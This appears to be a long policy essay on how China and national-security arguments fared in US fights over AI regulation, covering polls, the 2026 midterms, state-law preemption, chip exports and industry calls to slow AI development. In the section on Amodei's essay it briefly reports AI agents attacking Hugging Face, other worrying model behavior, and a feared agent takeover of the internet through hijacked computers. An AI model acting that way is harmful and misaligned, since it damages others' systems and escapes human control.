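No published experiment appears to have tested whether a message about China or national security raises Republican support for a safety measure. The nearest evidence is a pair of questions in the AI Policy Institute's June survey. Among Republicans, 65% supported government tests for national-security risks, and 66% supported a formal safety review for "serious risks" when the question compared AI to other products that affect public safety. The security language seems not to have raised Republican support, and Democrats were eight points less favorable to the security tests. But everyone answered both questions, and the questions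 also gave different arguments against the two measures.

A proper test would describe one bill to Republicans, such as compulsory testing of frontier models before release, and randomly assign them to one of five groups:

- The bill alone.
- A warning that developers could lose control of AI.
- A warning about stolen models and bioweapons that names no country.
- The same warning, with China as the thief.
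- A claim that America must beat China and that testing will protect its lead.

Half of each group would then read the deregulators' reply that testing delays American companies and lets China catch up. If support were higher among people who read about an unnamed thief than among those who read about loss of control, the advocates of security arguments would be right about their main claim. If the reply reduced support most in the group told that America must win, safety groups would have a reason to avoid that claim. If it reduced support equally in every group, avoiding the subject of China would not protect safety groups, because their opponents would bring it up anyway.

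If about 65% of Republicans supported the bill on its own, the experiment would need roughly 1,400 people in each group, or about 7,000 in all, for an 80% chance of detecting a five-point increase. The AI Policy Institute's survey had about 340 Republicans. Comparing how much the reply reduces support in each group would take several times more people.

### The 2026 midterms

The general election of November 3, 2026 was the first in which rival AI groups spent heavily. Gage counts $72.3 million from AI-focused super PACs, of which $27.9 million came from the deregulatory side and $44.4 million from safety groups and left-wing populists. Stan (2026) uses a different tracker in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* and gives a total of $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats.

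Sledge (2026) calculated in late October, in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, that the two main networks, Leading the Future and Public First, had spent $50.7 million on primaries, while only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. The most expensive fight was the Democratic primary in New York's 12th District. Leading the Future, the deregulatory network, spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, a co-author of the state's RAISE Act, and Public First spent about $15 million for him. Bores lost, but voters did not choose an opponent of safety rules, since the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety.

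In the general election, Leading the Future lost all three competitive races it chose. Its largest bet was on Darline Graham, the Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina. Her opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won. The network's other losing candidates were Republicans in Montana and North Carolina.

Among candidates backed by safety money, Democrats did better than Republicans. All four Democrats whom Gage lists as backed by Public First won, including Scott Wiener, the author of California's SB 1047. Of the five Republicans listed, only Senator Pete Ricketts of Nebraska won, despite the related nonprofit's project to support conservatives who favor safeguards.

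Party explains these results better than AI policy does. The table counts the candidates whom Gage names for each network, leaving out Leading the Future's other victories in safe seats:

| Network | Republicans who won | Democrats who won |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | 0 of 3 | 1 of 1 |
| Public First | 1 of 5 | 4 of 4 |
| Both | 1 of 8 | 5 of 5 |

The clearest example of the problem is Florida's 25th District, where the deregulatory network, Leading the Future, backed the Democrat, Jared Moskowitz, and the safety network, Public First, backed the Republican, Scott Singer. Moskowitz won, but as in the other races, the party label would have been enough to predict the winner.

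*How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) reports that Democrats gained more than 40 House seats and won control of Congress. Most Republicans in close races would have struggled that year whatever they thought of AI. The Democratic wave also makes the left-wing populist groups' record look better, because the ten candidates they opposed all lost, but most of them were Republicans. Estimating the effect of AI money would require comparing candidates who received it with others of the same party, in similar districts, who did not.

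Success rates are also misleading because an industry can raise its rate by giving money to candidates who are certain to win (White 2026, *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*). Fairshake, a network funded by cryptocurrency companies, claimed to have backed the winner in about 92% of its races. It won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favorite, but only 10 of 18 competitive ones. White (2026) reports in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* that crypto and AI groups together had lost nine of the first twelve competitive races with a result, but most of the money spent on those races came from crypto.

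Gage cites an NBC exit poll in which 56% of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote, and voters went against data centers in 40 of 41 local ballot measures. But someone who fears a higher electricity bill can vote against a data center without having an opinion on testing frontier models. The ballot results still suggest a limit to the appeal of beating China, since America would need data centers like these to do it.

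## How the China argument fared in the fights over state AI laws

Legislators have had to vote on actual AI laws, whereas polls can only pose a hypothetical choice between safety rules and a lead over China. From 2024 onward, opponents of state AI laws argued that these laws would help China, first to fight a single California bill and then to urge Congress to preempt them. Congress had not passed preemption by early December 2026, even though Republicans controlled both chambers in 2025 and 2026 and President Trump repeatedly asked for it.

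### California's SB 1047

State Senator Scott Wiener's bill would have required developers of the most advanced models to write protocols for preventing catastrophes and give their safety plans to the state attorney general, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). The attorney general could have held them liable if a model they directly controlled caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety. Developers would also have needed a way to turn such models off.

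Competition with China was one of many objections to SB-1047. Fortune (2024) reported that opponents called the bill vague and said it would concentrate power in a few rich companies, stifle startups and "let China take the lead in AI development". Critics also warned that founders could go to jail over innocent paperwork mistakes, a claim that The Nation (2024) treated as part of a misleading campaign. Andreessen Horowitz (2024) argued in a letter to Wiener that the bill would weaken America's global leadership in technology. R Street Institute's *Coalition Letter on California bill SB-1047* made a similar claim about leadership in AI.

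Responsible Statecraft's *Forget regs, AI CEOs got a need for speed to 'beat China'*, written before the 2024 election, observes that the industry widely used economic arguments in California, while national-security arguments seemed especially effective in Washington. This is plausible because state legislators have to worry about local employers but are not responsible for foreign policy.

This first fight provides little evidence about conservatives, because many of the bill's important opponents were Democrats. Roll Call (2024) describes a letter in which California members of Congress, including Zoe Lofgren, complained that the bill addressed hypothetical existential risks and largely ignored demonstrable ones such as deepfakes. Elon Musk, who was backing Trump for president, endorsed the bill. Astral Codex Ten describes his endorsement as especially welcome because opponents had tried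 to present the bill as an attempt by "nanny-state Democrats" to crush progress.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on September 29, 2024. He said it could give the public a "false sense of security" because it covered only large and expensive models, and he noted that 32 of the world's top 50 AI companies were based in California. Neither reason concerns China. Andreessen thanked him for siding with "California Dynamism, economic growth, and freedom to compute". The China argument probably contributed little to the bill's defeat.

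### The ten-year moratorium

In May 2025, House Republicans added a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation to Trump's tax-and-spending bill. Privacy Daily's *House Commerce Passes AI Moratorium Text Despite Mounting State Opposition* (2025) reports that Democratic state lawmakers objected under the Tenth Amendment, which reserves to the states powers the Constitution does not give the federal government. The full House passed the bill later that month.

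Senator Ted Cruz took up the moratorium in the Senate. Republicans were using reconciliation, a procedure that lets budget measures pass with a simple majority, so he had to tie the moratorium to federal money. His revised version offered states a share of $500 million to deploy AI if they suspended enforcement of certain AI laws for ten years. *Investing in AI and Beating China in the AI Race*, the Senate Commerce Committee's fact sheet defending the plan, warned that America would risk ceding its dominance to China unless Congress acted soon. It also said the pause was voluntary because states could decline the money.

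Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, disputed this in a statement published by the Senate Commerce Committee (2025). She said the text held $42 billion in broadband funding "hostage" and that forty state attorneys general opposed the moratorium. If she was right about the money, a rural state might have had to give up internet connections to keep its AI laws.

Even some of Cruz's allies on the right did not mention China. The Club for Growth, which campaigns for low taxes and light regulation, said that states like California and Colorado "shouldn't regulate AI to death", according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Conservatives, Little Tech, and Business Leaders Voice Support*.

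The Texas Tribune (2025) described the opposition to the moratorium as a rare alliance between Democrats and hardline Republicans, with outside groups lobbying senators. Senator Josh Hawley made the populist case against it on Steve Bannon's podcast. Arkansas Governor Sarah Huckabee Sanders led other Republican governors in asking Senate leaders to remove it.

At the end of June, Cruz tried to win over Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican who had long worked on children's safety online. Their compromise shortened the moratorium to five years. It exempted state laws that protected children or performers' voices and likenesses, unless those laws placed an undue burden on AI systems. A company sued under a child-safety law could therefore have argued that the law unduly burdened its AI. Cantwell said the deal would let Meta and TikTok escape such lawsuits, according to the Senate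 Commerce Committee's *Ranking Member Cantwell Says Blackburn-Cruz AI Moratorium Amendment Does Nothing*. Child-safety groups and Bannon's allies also attacked the deal.

Blackburn abandoned the deal about a day after announcing it. She said Congress should not block state protections until it had passed its own, such as the Kids Online Safety Act. She then forced a vote on the moratorium, and on July 1 the Senate removed it by 99 to 1. Law360's *White House Pushes Congress To Override State AI Laws* attributes the result to a backlash from state attorneys general of both parties, scores of consumer groups, and lawmakers on both sides.

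The margin exaggerates how many senators opposed preemption. Cruz himself voted to remove the moratorium once the deal had collapsed, and only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voted to keep it. Republicans held 53 seats, so if every Democrat opposed the moratorium, four Republican defections were enough to defeat it. The vote therefore shows that the China argument was not enough to hold a narrow majority together, but it doesn't show that 99 senators had judged the argument false.

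### The defense bill and Executive Order 14365

Republican leaders tried again in November to preempt state AI laws, this time through the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defense policy bill that Congress almost always passes. Alvarez (2025), in *Moratoriums and Federal Preemption of State Artificial Intelligence Laws Pose Serious Risks*, writes that the plan was first reported on November 17. Trump endorsed it the next day. House Majority Leader Steve Scalise was trying to put preemption in the bill, according to Axios' *Trump backs ban on state AI laws* (2025).

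Trump began his post by saying that overregulation by the states was threatening economic growth. Insurance Journal (2025) also quotes his warning that without a single federal standard "China will easily catch us in the AI race". Josh Vlasto of Leading the Future made the same argument in TechCrunch's *The race to regulate AI sparks shutdown*. But Nathan Leamer, who ran the network's advocacy arm, supported preemption even with no new federal consumer protections for AI. He thought courts could deal with harms afterwards under existing law. A Republican who wanted a national standard could reasonably worry that preemption would pass without one.

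By early December, Scalise had conceded that preemption would not be in the defense bill. Some Republicans had opposed including it, and Belanger (2025), in *Republicans drop Trump-ordered block on state AI laws from defense bill*, says they joined critics who wanted states to be able to respond quickly to new risks. Senator Mike Rounds suggested using some of the states' ideas in a national policy, according to Roll Call (2025). Members of Congress also like to keep unrelated matters out of the defense bill, so some may have objected only to using that bill. Still, the argument about beating China failed again, even though it should be most persuasive in a bill about defense.

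Trump then acted without Congress, signing Executive Order 14365 on December 11, 2025. The order told the attorney general to form a task force whose "sole responsibility" would be to challenge state AI laws in court. It also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for the part of their federal broadband money not needed for building networks. Axios' *What Trump could do next on state AI laws* (2025) had predicted that an order of this kind would have far less force than legislation. A president can sue a state or attach conditions to some grants, but he cannot repeal state laws.

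The America First Policy Institute supported the order partly because of China, but asked the administration to act against "only the most egregious state excesses". Its main example was Colorado's AI Act, which it said forced diversity, equity and inclusion into AI systems and helped China by burdening developers. The child-safety and transparency laws it defended, such as those in Utah and Arkansas, also cost companies money to obey, but it did not say they helped China. The institute seems to have chosen which laws to oppose on other grounds and then cited China against them.

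Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, who is hawkish on China, opposed the order. In The Fulcrum's *President Trump Should Put America's AI Interests First*, he argued that it undermined federalism and served Silicon Valley, and he noted that Republican governors had opposed such an order for months. He also wanted Trump to stop selling advanced chips to China, and he accused David Sacks, who had lobbied for the order, of weakening America's ability to dominate AI. This is a rare case of someone using competition with China to defend state laws, but Steinhauser already worked for a safety group. Joe Allen, Bannon's ally, made a simpler objection before Trump signed, saying that handing AI to "tech corps and an ineffective Congress" would be a disaster for the president.

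### The federal proposals of 2026

On March 20, 2026, the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". Under its framework, states could not act contrary to a national strategy "to achieve global AI dominance", though they would keep their zoning powers and control over their own use of AI. If Congress had adopted that wording, a company could have challenged a state law by arguing that it slowed America in the AI race. Axios' *Trump AI plan urges Congress to overrule states* (2026) reports that House Republican leaders welcomed the framework, but promised "important protections for American families" along with global leadership.

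Blackburn's own draft went much further in that direction. She wanted "one federal rulebook for AI" and said it would help America win the race. Few in the deregulatory camp would call the protections she attached to it light regulation. Biometric Update lists a duty of care for AI developers, safeguards for minors, and an end to Section 230, the law that shields online platforms from liability for what their users post.

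In July, Cruz moved toward Blackburn by saying he expected to support a children's privacy bill from her with narrow preemption. NAMIC (2026), an insurance trade association, called this a pivot from his earlier position. His committee approved the Kids Online Safety Act on August 5 (Liu, 2026, *Senate Committee Advances Four Bills Aimed at Protecting Children Online*).

States had meanwhile kept passing laws. The Next Web's *Trump wants to stop states from regulating AI* (2026) counts 1,208 state AI bills introduced in 2025, of which 145 (12%) were enacted. Most of Sacks's "1,200 different AI laws" were therefore bills that failed. The White House pressed Republican allies in Florida and Utah to hold back, according to MultiState's *White House Campaign Against State AI Legislation Gains Momentum in 2026* (2026). But in June, Levy's *Just months after Trump warned states not to regulate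 AI* (2026) still found lawmakers of both parties regulating AI.

Representatives Jay Obernolte (R-California) and Lori Trahan (D-Massachusetts) made the most serious attempt at a bargain. Their June 2026 draft would have preempted state laws for three years. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), a safety group said the draft did too little about "the dangers of advanced AI". In July they introduced it as the FRONTIER Act, which requires risk-management frameworks, independent audits and incident reports, with heavier duties for larger developers. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) quotes Obernolte's promise that the bill would protect Americans from catastrophic risk and keep the United States "the global leader in AI".

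The FRONTIER Act is much narrower than the 2025 moratorium. It would stop states from placing new duties on AI developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. States could still protect minors, regulate businesses that use AI, and enforce laws that apply to everyone. Trahan chose to give responsibility to the Commerce Department so that it would be "out in the open" and not "buried inside the national security apparatus". Advocates of the security argument expect conservatives to prefer a security agency, so her choice could lose the bill some Republican votes.

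In September, after the industry had issued new warnings about frontier models, Speaker Mike Johnson said that companies could regulate themselves. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) quotes him as saying that under a moratorium on AI development, America would "lose our edge to China". The FRONTIER Act contains no such moratorium, and the people Johnson was answering mostly wanted tests and disclosure. Trump called the issue a "hoax" and said that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president.

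Several Republicans disagreed, though their bills differed widely:

- Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal wanted the Energy Department to test advanced models for dangers including loss of control.
- Nathaniel Moran, working with the Democrat Ted Lieu, wanted powerful models to have a "kill switch" and the Department of Homeland Security to be able to order shutdowns.
- John Kennedy proposed a kill switch that the companies would control.

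Kennedy nevertheless told Everett and Gold that passing an AI bill would be "impossible" before the midterms and probably also during the session after them (*Congress' AI safety window is closing*, 2026).

The Democratic victory in the House then changed the form preemption was likely to take. On November 19, Trahan called for "floor preemption", under which federal law would replace weaker state laws but leave stricter ones standing. California could still require tougher audits than Congress did, and companies would lose the single standard that was their main reason for wanting preemption. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reported on November 29 that supporters of the bill were rewriting it to protect stronger state rules before the new House meets in January.

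### What moved conservatives

| Fight | Who cited China or American leadership | Main objections from the right | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, 2024 | Investors, think tanks and other critics | None of importance; Musk supported the bill | Veto, for other stated reasons |
| Moratorium, 2025 | Cruz | Children, states' powers, distrust of Big Tech | Senate removed it, 99 to 1 |
| Defense bill, 2025 | Trump, Leading the Future | States' ability to respond, use of the defense bill | Leaders dropped it |
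| Executive order, 2025 | America First Policy Institute, among its supporters | States' powers, distrust of Big Tech | In force, but state laws remain |
| Federal bills, 2026 | White House, Johnson, Obernolte | Children, and in a few cases loss of control | No law by early December |

The federalism argument united the most opponents because governors could use it to defend their states' laws without defending any particular one. But it was not decisive for everyone. Blackburn accepted a five-year moratorium when she thought it protected children and performers, and she later proposed a national rulebook of her own, which suggests that state power was not her main concern.

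Blackburn's and Cruz's behavior suggests that children's safety mattered more in the Senate than the China argument. Cruz added exemptions for child-safety laws when he needed Blackburn's vote in 2025, and in 2026 he offered to support her children's bill. He did not try to persuade her with better evidence about China. The demand for stronger state rules also continued after the moratorium fight. A supporter of children's online safety told The Daily Signal, a conservative outlet, that she wanted federal law to be "a floor rather than a ceiling", because states can respond to parents faster than Washington can. Trahan later asked for the same thing.

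Distrust of Big Tech is harder to separate from concern for children, because many conservatives distrust these companies for what social media has done to children. But that distrust did make preemption look like a favor to Silicon Valley, which is how Steinhauser and Allen both described it. Jobs probably mattered less. Steinhauser mentions workers' fears, but the fight over the moratorium was much more about children and the states than about layoffs.

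Some of this conservatism also predates the fights in Congress. On January 29, 2025, before the House proposed its moratorium, 33 conservative intellectuals published a manifesto that criticized AI development and called for much more government regulation in the name of the family. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute replied that the signers wanted "unnamed elites" to reshape society. The Lexington Institute's *AI Values Take Center Stage in Senate Hearing, Sen. Cruz Announcement* answered the manifesto with Cruz's warning about a Chinese victory, which did not address the signers' complaint about what American companies were doing to American families.

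A safety argument based on China played almost no part in these fights. Apart from Steinhauser, the conservatives who defended state laws did not say that those laws would stop Chinese spies or help America win. Hawley's testing bill addresses severe risks, but through a federal program that does not depend on state law. Safety groups can therefore count the moratorium's defeat as a victory, but not as evidence that national-security arguments bring conservatives to AI safety. The defeat also does not show that those conservatives would vote for mandatory tests of frontier models, because most of them were defending laws on other subjects.

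### Whether the argument won over the president instead

Deregulators lost in Congress, but they had arguably already persuaded Trump, whose support mattered most. He cited China when he asked for preemption in November 2025. He then issued Executive Order 14365 and sent Congress a framework built around AI dominance. In May 2026, he cited America's lead when he refused to sign the testing order.

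The order also seems to have had some effect. Elon Musk's xAI and the Justice Department challenged Colorado's AI Act in court. Before any judge ruled, Colorado replaced the act with a weaker law based on giving people notice, which Governor Jared Polis signed on May 14, 2026. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group that opposes preemption, said the new version removed "many important safety and testing requirements". In July, the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement under which federal law would override laws like Colorado's where they conflicted with a federal regulatory scheme.

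It is less clear that the China argument caused any of this. Colorado's legislature had already amended the act once, and businesses had their own reasons to oppose it. Trump's advisers included investors who wanted fewer rules, and his November post put economic growth before China. He might have signed the same order even if China had been years behind. The group's director, Alan Butler, also says a president has no authority to "eliminate" state laws. At the end of November, it was still unclear whether a court or Congress would decide the question first.

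The China argument may also have worked differently on the president and Congress because their tasks differed. If Congress does nothing, state laws remain in force, so supporters of preemption have to assemble a majority, and they repeatedly lost Republicans who cared more about children or their states. A federal safety law also needs a majority, but deregulators only have to block it, so the China argument could be strong enough to keep a testing bill from reaching a vote even though it was too weak to pass a moratorium. In 2024, according to Responsible Statecraft, Scalise was already saying that Republicans would support no meaningful AI regulation, in order to preserve American technological dominance.

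From January 2027, House Republicans will no longer be able to block such a bill by themselves, but Trump can still veto it, as Londono points out. Overriding him would require a two-thirds vote in each chamber, so many Republicans would have to reject his claim that rules help China.

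## What happened to alliances when chip policy and company positions changed

To override a veto, many Republicans would have to disagree with Trump about what competition with China requires. Two changes since late 2025 have shown which ones will. In December 2025, Trump decided to let Nvidia sell one of its advanced chips to China, so China hawks had to choose between supporting him and sticking to their own policy. In September 2026, the heads of the leading American AI companies called for slower development, so politicians who had defended those companies' freedom to race China had to decide whether to keep defending it.

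### The reopening of chip sales

America's AI Action Plan called for tighter export controls in July 2025. Five months later, the administration announced that it would let Nvidia export its H200 chip to China. At a Council on Foreign Relations briefing the next day, Chris McGuire called this "a sea change", because both the Biden and Trump administrations had made limits on advanced computing the core of their efforts to protect American technology. The government would take a 25% cut of the sales, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic boss Dario Amodei slams Trump over ‘crazy’ decision* (2026).

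Both supporters and opponents of the sales said they wanted America to lead. Nvidia and David Sacks thought the sales would keep Chinese companies dependent on American technology and take business from Huawei. Opponents thought the chips were what China lacked. Chhabra (2025), Anthropic's head of national security policy, had told a Senate committee days earlier that America's lead at the frontier depended on energy, talent and, above all, computing power. The chips would give China more computing power.

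This dispute was partly about what kind of technology AI is. In Analytics India Magazine, Dario Amodei summarizes the case for sales as America needing to "bind them into US supply chains". He thought this might make sense for network equipment, but not for something as powerful as AI. In Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Says Selling Advanced AI Chips to China Is ‘Crazy’* (2026), he compared the sales to "selling nuclear weapons to North Korea". A dependent customer is an asset if AI is an ordinary commercial product, but if AI is more like a weapon, the buyer's reliance on future shipments does little to reassure the seller.

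The two sides' positions also depended on different predictions about what Chinese companies would buy. If they bought the H200 instead of Huawei's chips, Huawei would lose money that it could have spent on catching up. If they bought both, China would gain computing power and keep its own chip industry growing. People who shared the goal of beating China could therefore support opposite policies, depending on which outcome they expected.

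Almost everyone outside the White House kept their position:

- Nvidia and Sacks had favored sales to China before the decision.
- Amodei had wanted stronger controls since at least January 2025. In July 2026, when officials were considering limits on open-weight models, he opposed a ban and asked for tighter chip controls instead, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026).
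- Hawks such as FDD Action still wanted Congress to tighten the controls, and so did safety advocates such as Brendan Steinhauser.

The administration changed its position on chips, while hawks and safety groups kept theirs. Their alliance therefore survived, but it could not stop the sales.

The push for tighter export controls also had little success in Congress. In December 2025, congressional leaders left two opposite policies out of the defense bill: preemption and Senator Jim Banks's bill to make chip companies serve American customers before exporting. Supporters of each said it would help America beat China. In June 2026, hawks were still asking Congress to act. The Commerce Department next tightened controls with its November 19 rule, which restricts Chinese companies' access to computing power overseas. Export controls survived, but with a large exception for the H200.

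### Amodei's call for a slower pace

In early September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic, warned in widely read posts that AI development was accelerating dangerously. He had quit Anthropic over safety fears. Four days after the posts, on September 12, Amodei published an essay asking the whole industry to slow down.

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives two reasons. The first is that AI had begun to help build the next generation of AI, a process called recursive self-improvement, and progress had sped up drastically since about the summer. The second is the OpenAI agents' attack on Hugging Face. Amodei worried that within six to 12 months, a more capable group of agents with similar faults could take over the entire internet through a network of hijacked computers, causing perhaps hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

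He did not ask companies to stop training models. His plan has three steps, which need not come strictly in order:

1. Each frontier developer gives outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed to this at once.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this would need government support because of legal obstacles.
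3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, with ways to verify compliance.

Amodei thought a slowdown made little sense in 2023 because models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of later ones. By 2026, he thought researchers could learn a great deal from current models, and that an extra year or two would greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong.

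In a passage quoted by Shultz (2026) in *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China*, Amodei says that any slowdown in AI development should be "limited by the lead" that American companies have over authoritarian regimes, chiefly the Chinese Communist Party. If American companies slowed by more than that, he expects that projects associated with the party would pull ahead and take the risks the companies were trying to prevent. Even if those projects avoided disaster, he thinks China could then dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones.

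The limit is tight because recent measurements put the American lead at roughly three to eight months, and Amodei wants a year or two. The missing four to 21 months would have to come from a longer American lead or from Chinese restraint, and he asks for both. *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that he wanted Washington to sell China no powerful chips or chipmaking equipment, and to crack down on smuggling and on remote access to data centers outside China. Unless China slows down too, his plan needs these controls to buy time, much as his earlier entente strategy did, so he was not adding them just to please hawks.

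In November, Amodei (2026) again supported both safety coordination with China and "holding the line on export controls" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He called a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because, he argued, authoritarian states must not build AI first. The essay also outlines a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and a way to pace the frontier.

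Critics attacked Amodei's treatment of China from both sides. *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China* (Leavy, 2026) sided with Trump's instincts about the race, while China's commerce ministry called Amodei's essay proof that America was seeking "technological hegemony in AI". Shultz objected that Amodei had no evidence that people in China were unconcerned about losing control of AI. He also disputed the claim that American companies were carefully preventing such risks, since OpenAI had just admitted to six more cases of worrying behavior by its models. That objection is fair, because the incident that most alarmed Amodei began at an American company.

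In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) agrees that America cannot simply stop while China continues, but asks what a "lead" means. One country might have the best model while the other uses AI in more factories and has better robots. This is a problem for Amodei's plan because the size of the lead determines how long companies may slow down. Bauschard also accuses Amodei of assuming that AI would obey the Chinese state while warning that it might obey nobody. This objection is less convincing because Amodei's warning about China covers both possibilities.

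### The answers from companies and Washington

*'All Together Now' in AI* (Parekh, 2026) reports that by the evening of September 12, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had publicly agreed. Satya Nadella of Microsoft also supported the idea. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had dissented two days earlier, consistent with his views on chip sales and his interest in selling more chips.

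For several of these companies, supporting a slowdown was a large change. OpenAI had cited China throughout its 2025 request for relief from state laws, and Musk had reportedly lobbied against the voluntary testing order four months earlier. The companies did not necessarily support binding rules, however, and they had an obvious reason to prefer limits that applied to all of them.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous but did not want the industry to regulate itself. He noted that Anthropic was winning the commercial race and preparing to go public. A leading company has reason to favor a limit on the pace of AI development, but that would not explain why its rivals agreed to one.

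Speaking in Ireland on September 13, Trump blamed the warnings on "negative forces" and said, "Whoever wins AI wins." Basu (2026) reports in *Washington's AI paralysis* that Sacks told companies worried about the pace to slow themselves down without using Washington to force their competitors to do the same. House Speaker Mike Johnson agreed that companies could slow down without Congress. He said he would recall the House for a vote "if we had the solution", but first wanted a meeting of Trump, congressional leaders and the heads of the major laboratories.

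Sacks's answer is hard to reconcile with his argument about China. In July, he had warned that America would lose if it slowed itself down. But if OpenAI and Anthropic slowed down voluntarily, Moonshot would catch up just as fast as if a law had slowed them. Sacks might have expected other American companies to keep going, or he might have doubted that OpenAI and Anthropic would slow down. In either case, his answer suggests that he objected more to government control than to lost time.

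His suggestion also ignores competition among the American companies, which is why Amodei acted alone on evaluators but wanted an agreement on pace.

Outside evaluators are the part of Amodei's plan that has advanced furthest. Anthropic had begun working with them by November. Amodei also writes that the White House had by then issued an Accord on Super Intelligence advocating similar steps across the industry. The administration had thus accepted part of the proposal, though it advocated these steps rather than requiring them. Laws on testing or pace were still only proposals on December 2, when Mowshowitz reviewed the new essay in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026). Mowshowitz complained that Amodei asserts that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job, but doesn't really argue for it.

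### Republicans who wanted to slow down or test

Mike Rogers, the Republican Senate nominee in Michigan and a Trump ally, broke with the president's position within days of the essay. Basu quotes him as saying that Amodei's warning had convinced him "we must slow down development" so that the government could catch up. This is a clear case of a conservative changing his view, and he attributed the change to a warning about AI itself. But he was running in a swing state where many voters wanted safeguards, and as a candidate he could not vote in Congress.

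Senator Josh Hawley had to change his position much less. By mid-September, he was investigating AI's "existential risk", but he and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal had already written their bill for Energy Department tests. The bill would require developers to undergo the tests before release if their systems used more than a set amount of computing power (Biometric Update, *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*). On September 15, the two senators were pressing congressional leaders for a vote (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). The bill had not become law by early December.

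Senate Majority Leader John Thune, a Republican, was also working on a bill with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar and with Ted Cruz, which gave it more powerful sponsors. LaCasse (2026) reports that some people close to the talks said a resignation at Anthropic had largely motivated the bill. But *US AI bill on horizon with Senate leader as cosponsor* (Whitford, 2026) reports that Klobuchar had said on July 30 that she and Thune would advance a bill "immediately" after the August recess. Coxon's warning may have added urgency to an effort that was already under way.

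Cruz's part in the bill is more surprising, since he had objected even to mild rules in 2025. Semafor quotes him as saying the bill would address "catastrophic risks involving biological or nuclear threats", and his description of it did not mention China. He was willing to negotiate rules for these dangers, which suggests that security arguments can persuade a leading deregulator.

The negotiators considered strong powers:

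- Companies would have a "duty of care" to take reasonable steps against harm, and the commerce secretary could demand proof that they were doing so, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026).
- Federal courts would have a role in enforcement, as Rozen (2026), in *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*, explains.
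- The government could block unsafe models, and federal law would override state AI laws, according to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*.

The negotiators could not agree on how far to go. Anthropic was also an obstacle, according to Newsquawk, a financial news service. The company wanted to require developers to disclose risks publicly, but it objected to giving the Commerce Department an ongoing power to seek injunctions. In June, Anthropic had proposed letting the government block models that failed independent tests. The two positions are compatible, since an ongoing power could reach well beyond a failed test, but they show that parties who agreed about the danger still disagreed about enforcement.

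Safety groups objected to other parts of the plan. On September 16, Americans for Responsible Innovation, or ARI (2026), published a letter to Senate leaders from a coalition that included Consumer Reports, Common Sense Media and the conservative Institute for Family Studies. The signers wanted government-set standards, mandatory independent audits and a federal floor that would let states go further. They cited the summer's incidents, whistleblowers and the companies' broken promises. They mentioned national security once and did not argue that rules would help America beat China.

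Thune continued to support guardrails for frontier models while Trump saw no role for Congress (Kight, Nichols and Santaliz, 2026, *Thune sees role for Congress on AI*). On September 23, Thune called the threats real and said that Trump was "not really dug in" against guardrails (Kight, 2026, *Thune believes Trump is willing to listen on AI guardrails*). The later White House accord somewhat supports Thune's judgment, at least for voluntary measures.

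But by September 29 the talks had stalled. *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reports that it was unclear whether the senators could even introduce a bill before the election. Congress had passed no such law by early December. Democrats will control Congress from January, so Thune's support will matter less in deciding which bills reach a vote.

### Sanders and Bannon on one stage

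On September 15, Senator Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon appeared at the Future of Life Institute's "Pro-Human Assembly" in Washington. The planned speakers included Coxon, Senator Marsha Blackburn, union leaders, clergy and the mother of a boy who died by suicide after talking to a chatbot (Curi, 2026, *Coxon, Bernie and Bannon unite for "pro-human" AI*). The institute's declaration called for protecting human agency, avoiding concentrated power and holding companies accountable.

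Sanders and Bannon agreed on little about China. *AI alarm brings Bernie, Bannon together at D.C. summit* (Curi, 2026) reports that Sanders wanted Trump to negotiate a treaty with President Xi Jinping to pause the development of advanced AI. Bannon wanted to "quarantine" the entire AI industry from the Chinese Communist Party before turning to rules at home, and demanded that China get no American chips. Opposition to the power of technology companies united them. Bannon said Americans would no longer be "supplicants to the oligarchs", and Sanders told AI executives to stop funding campaigns against candidates who favored guardrails.

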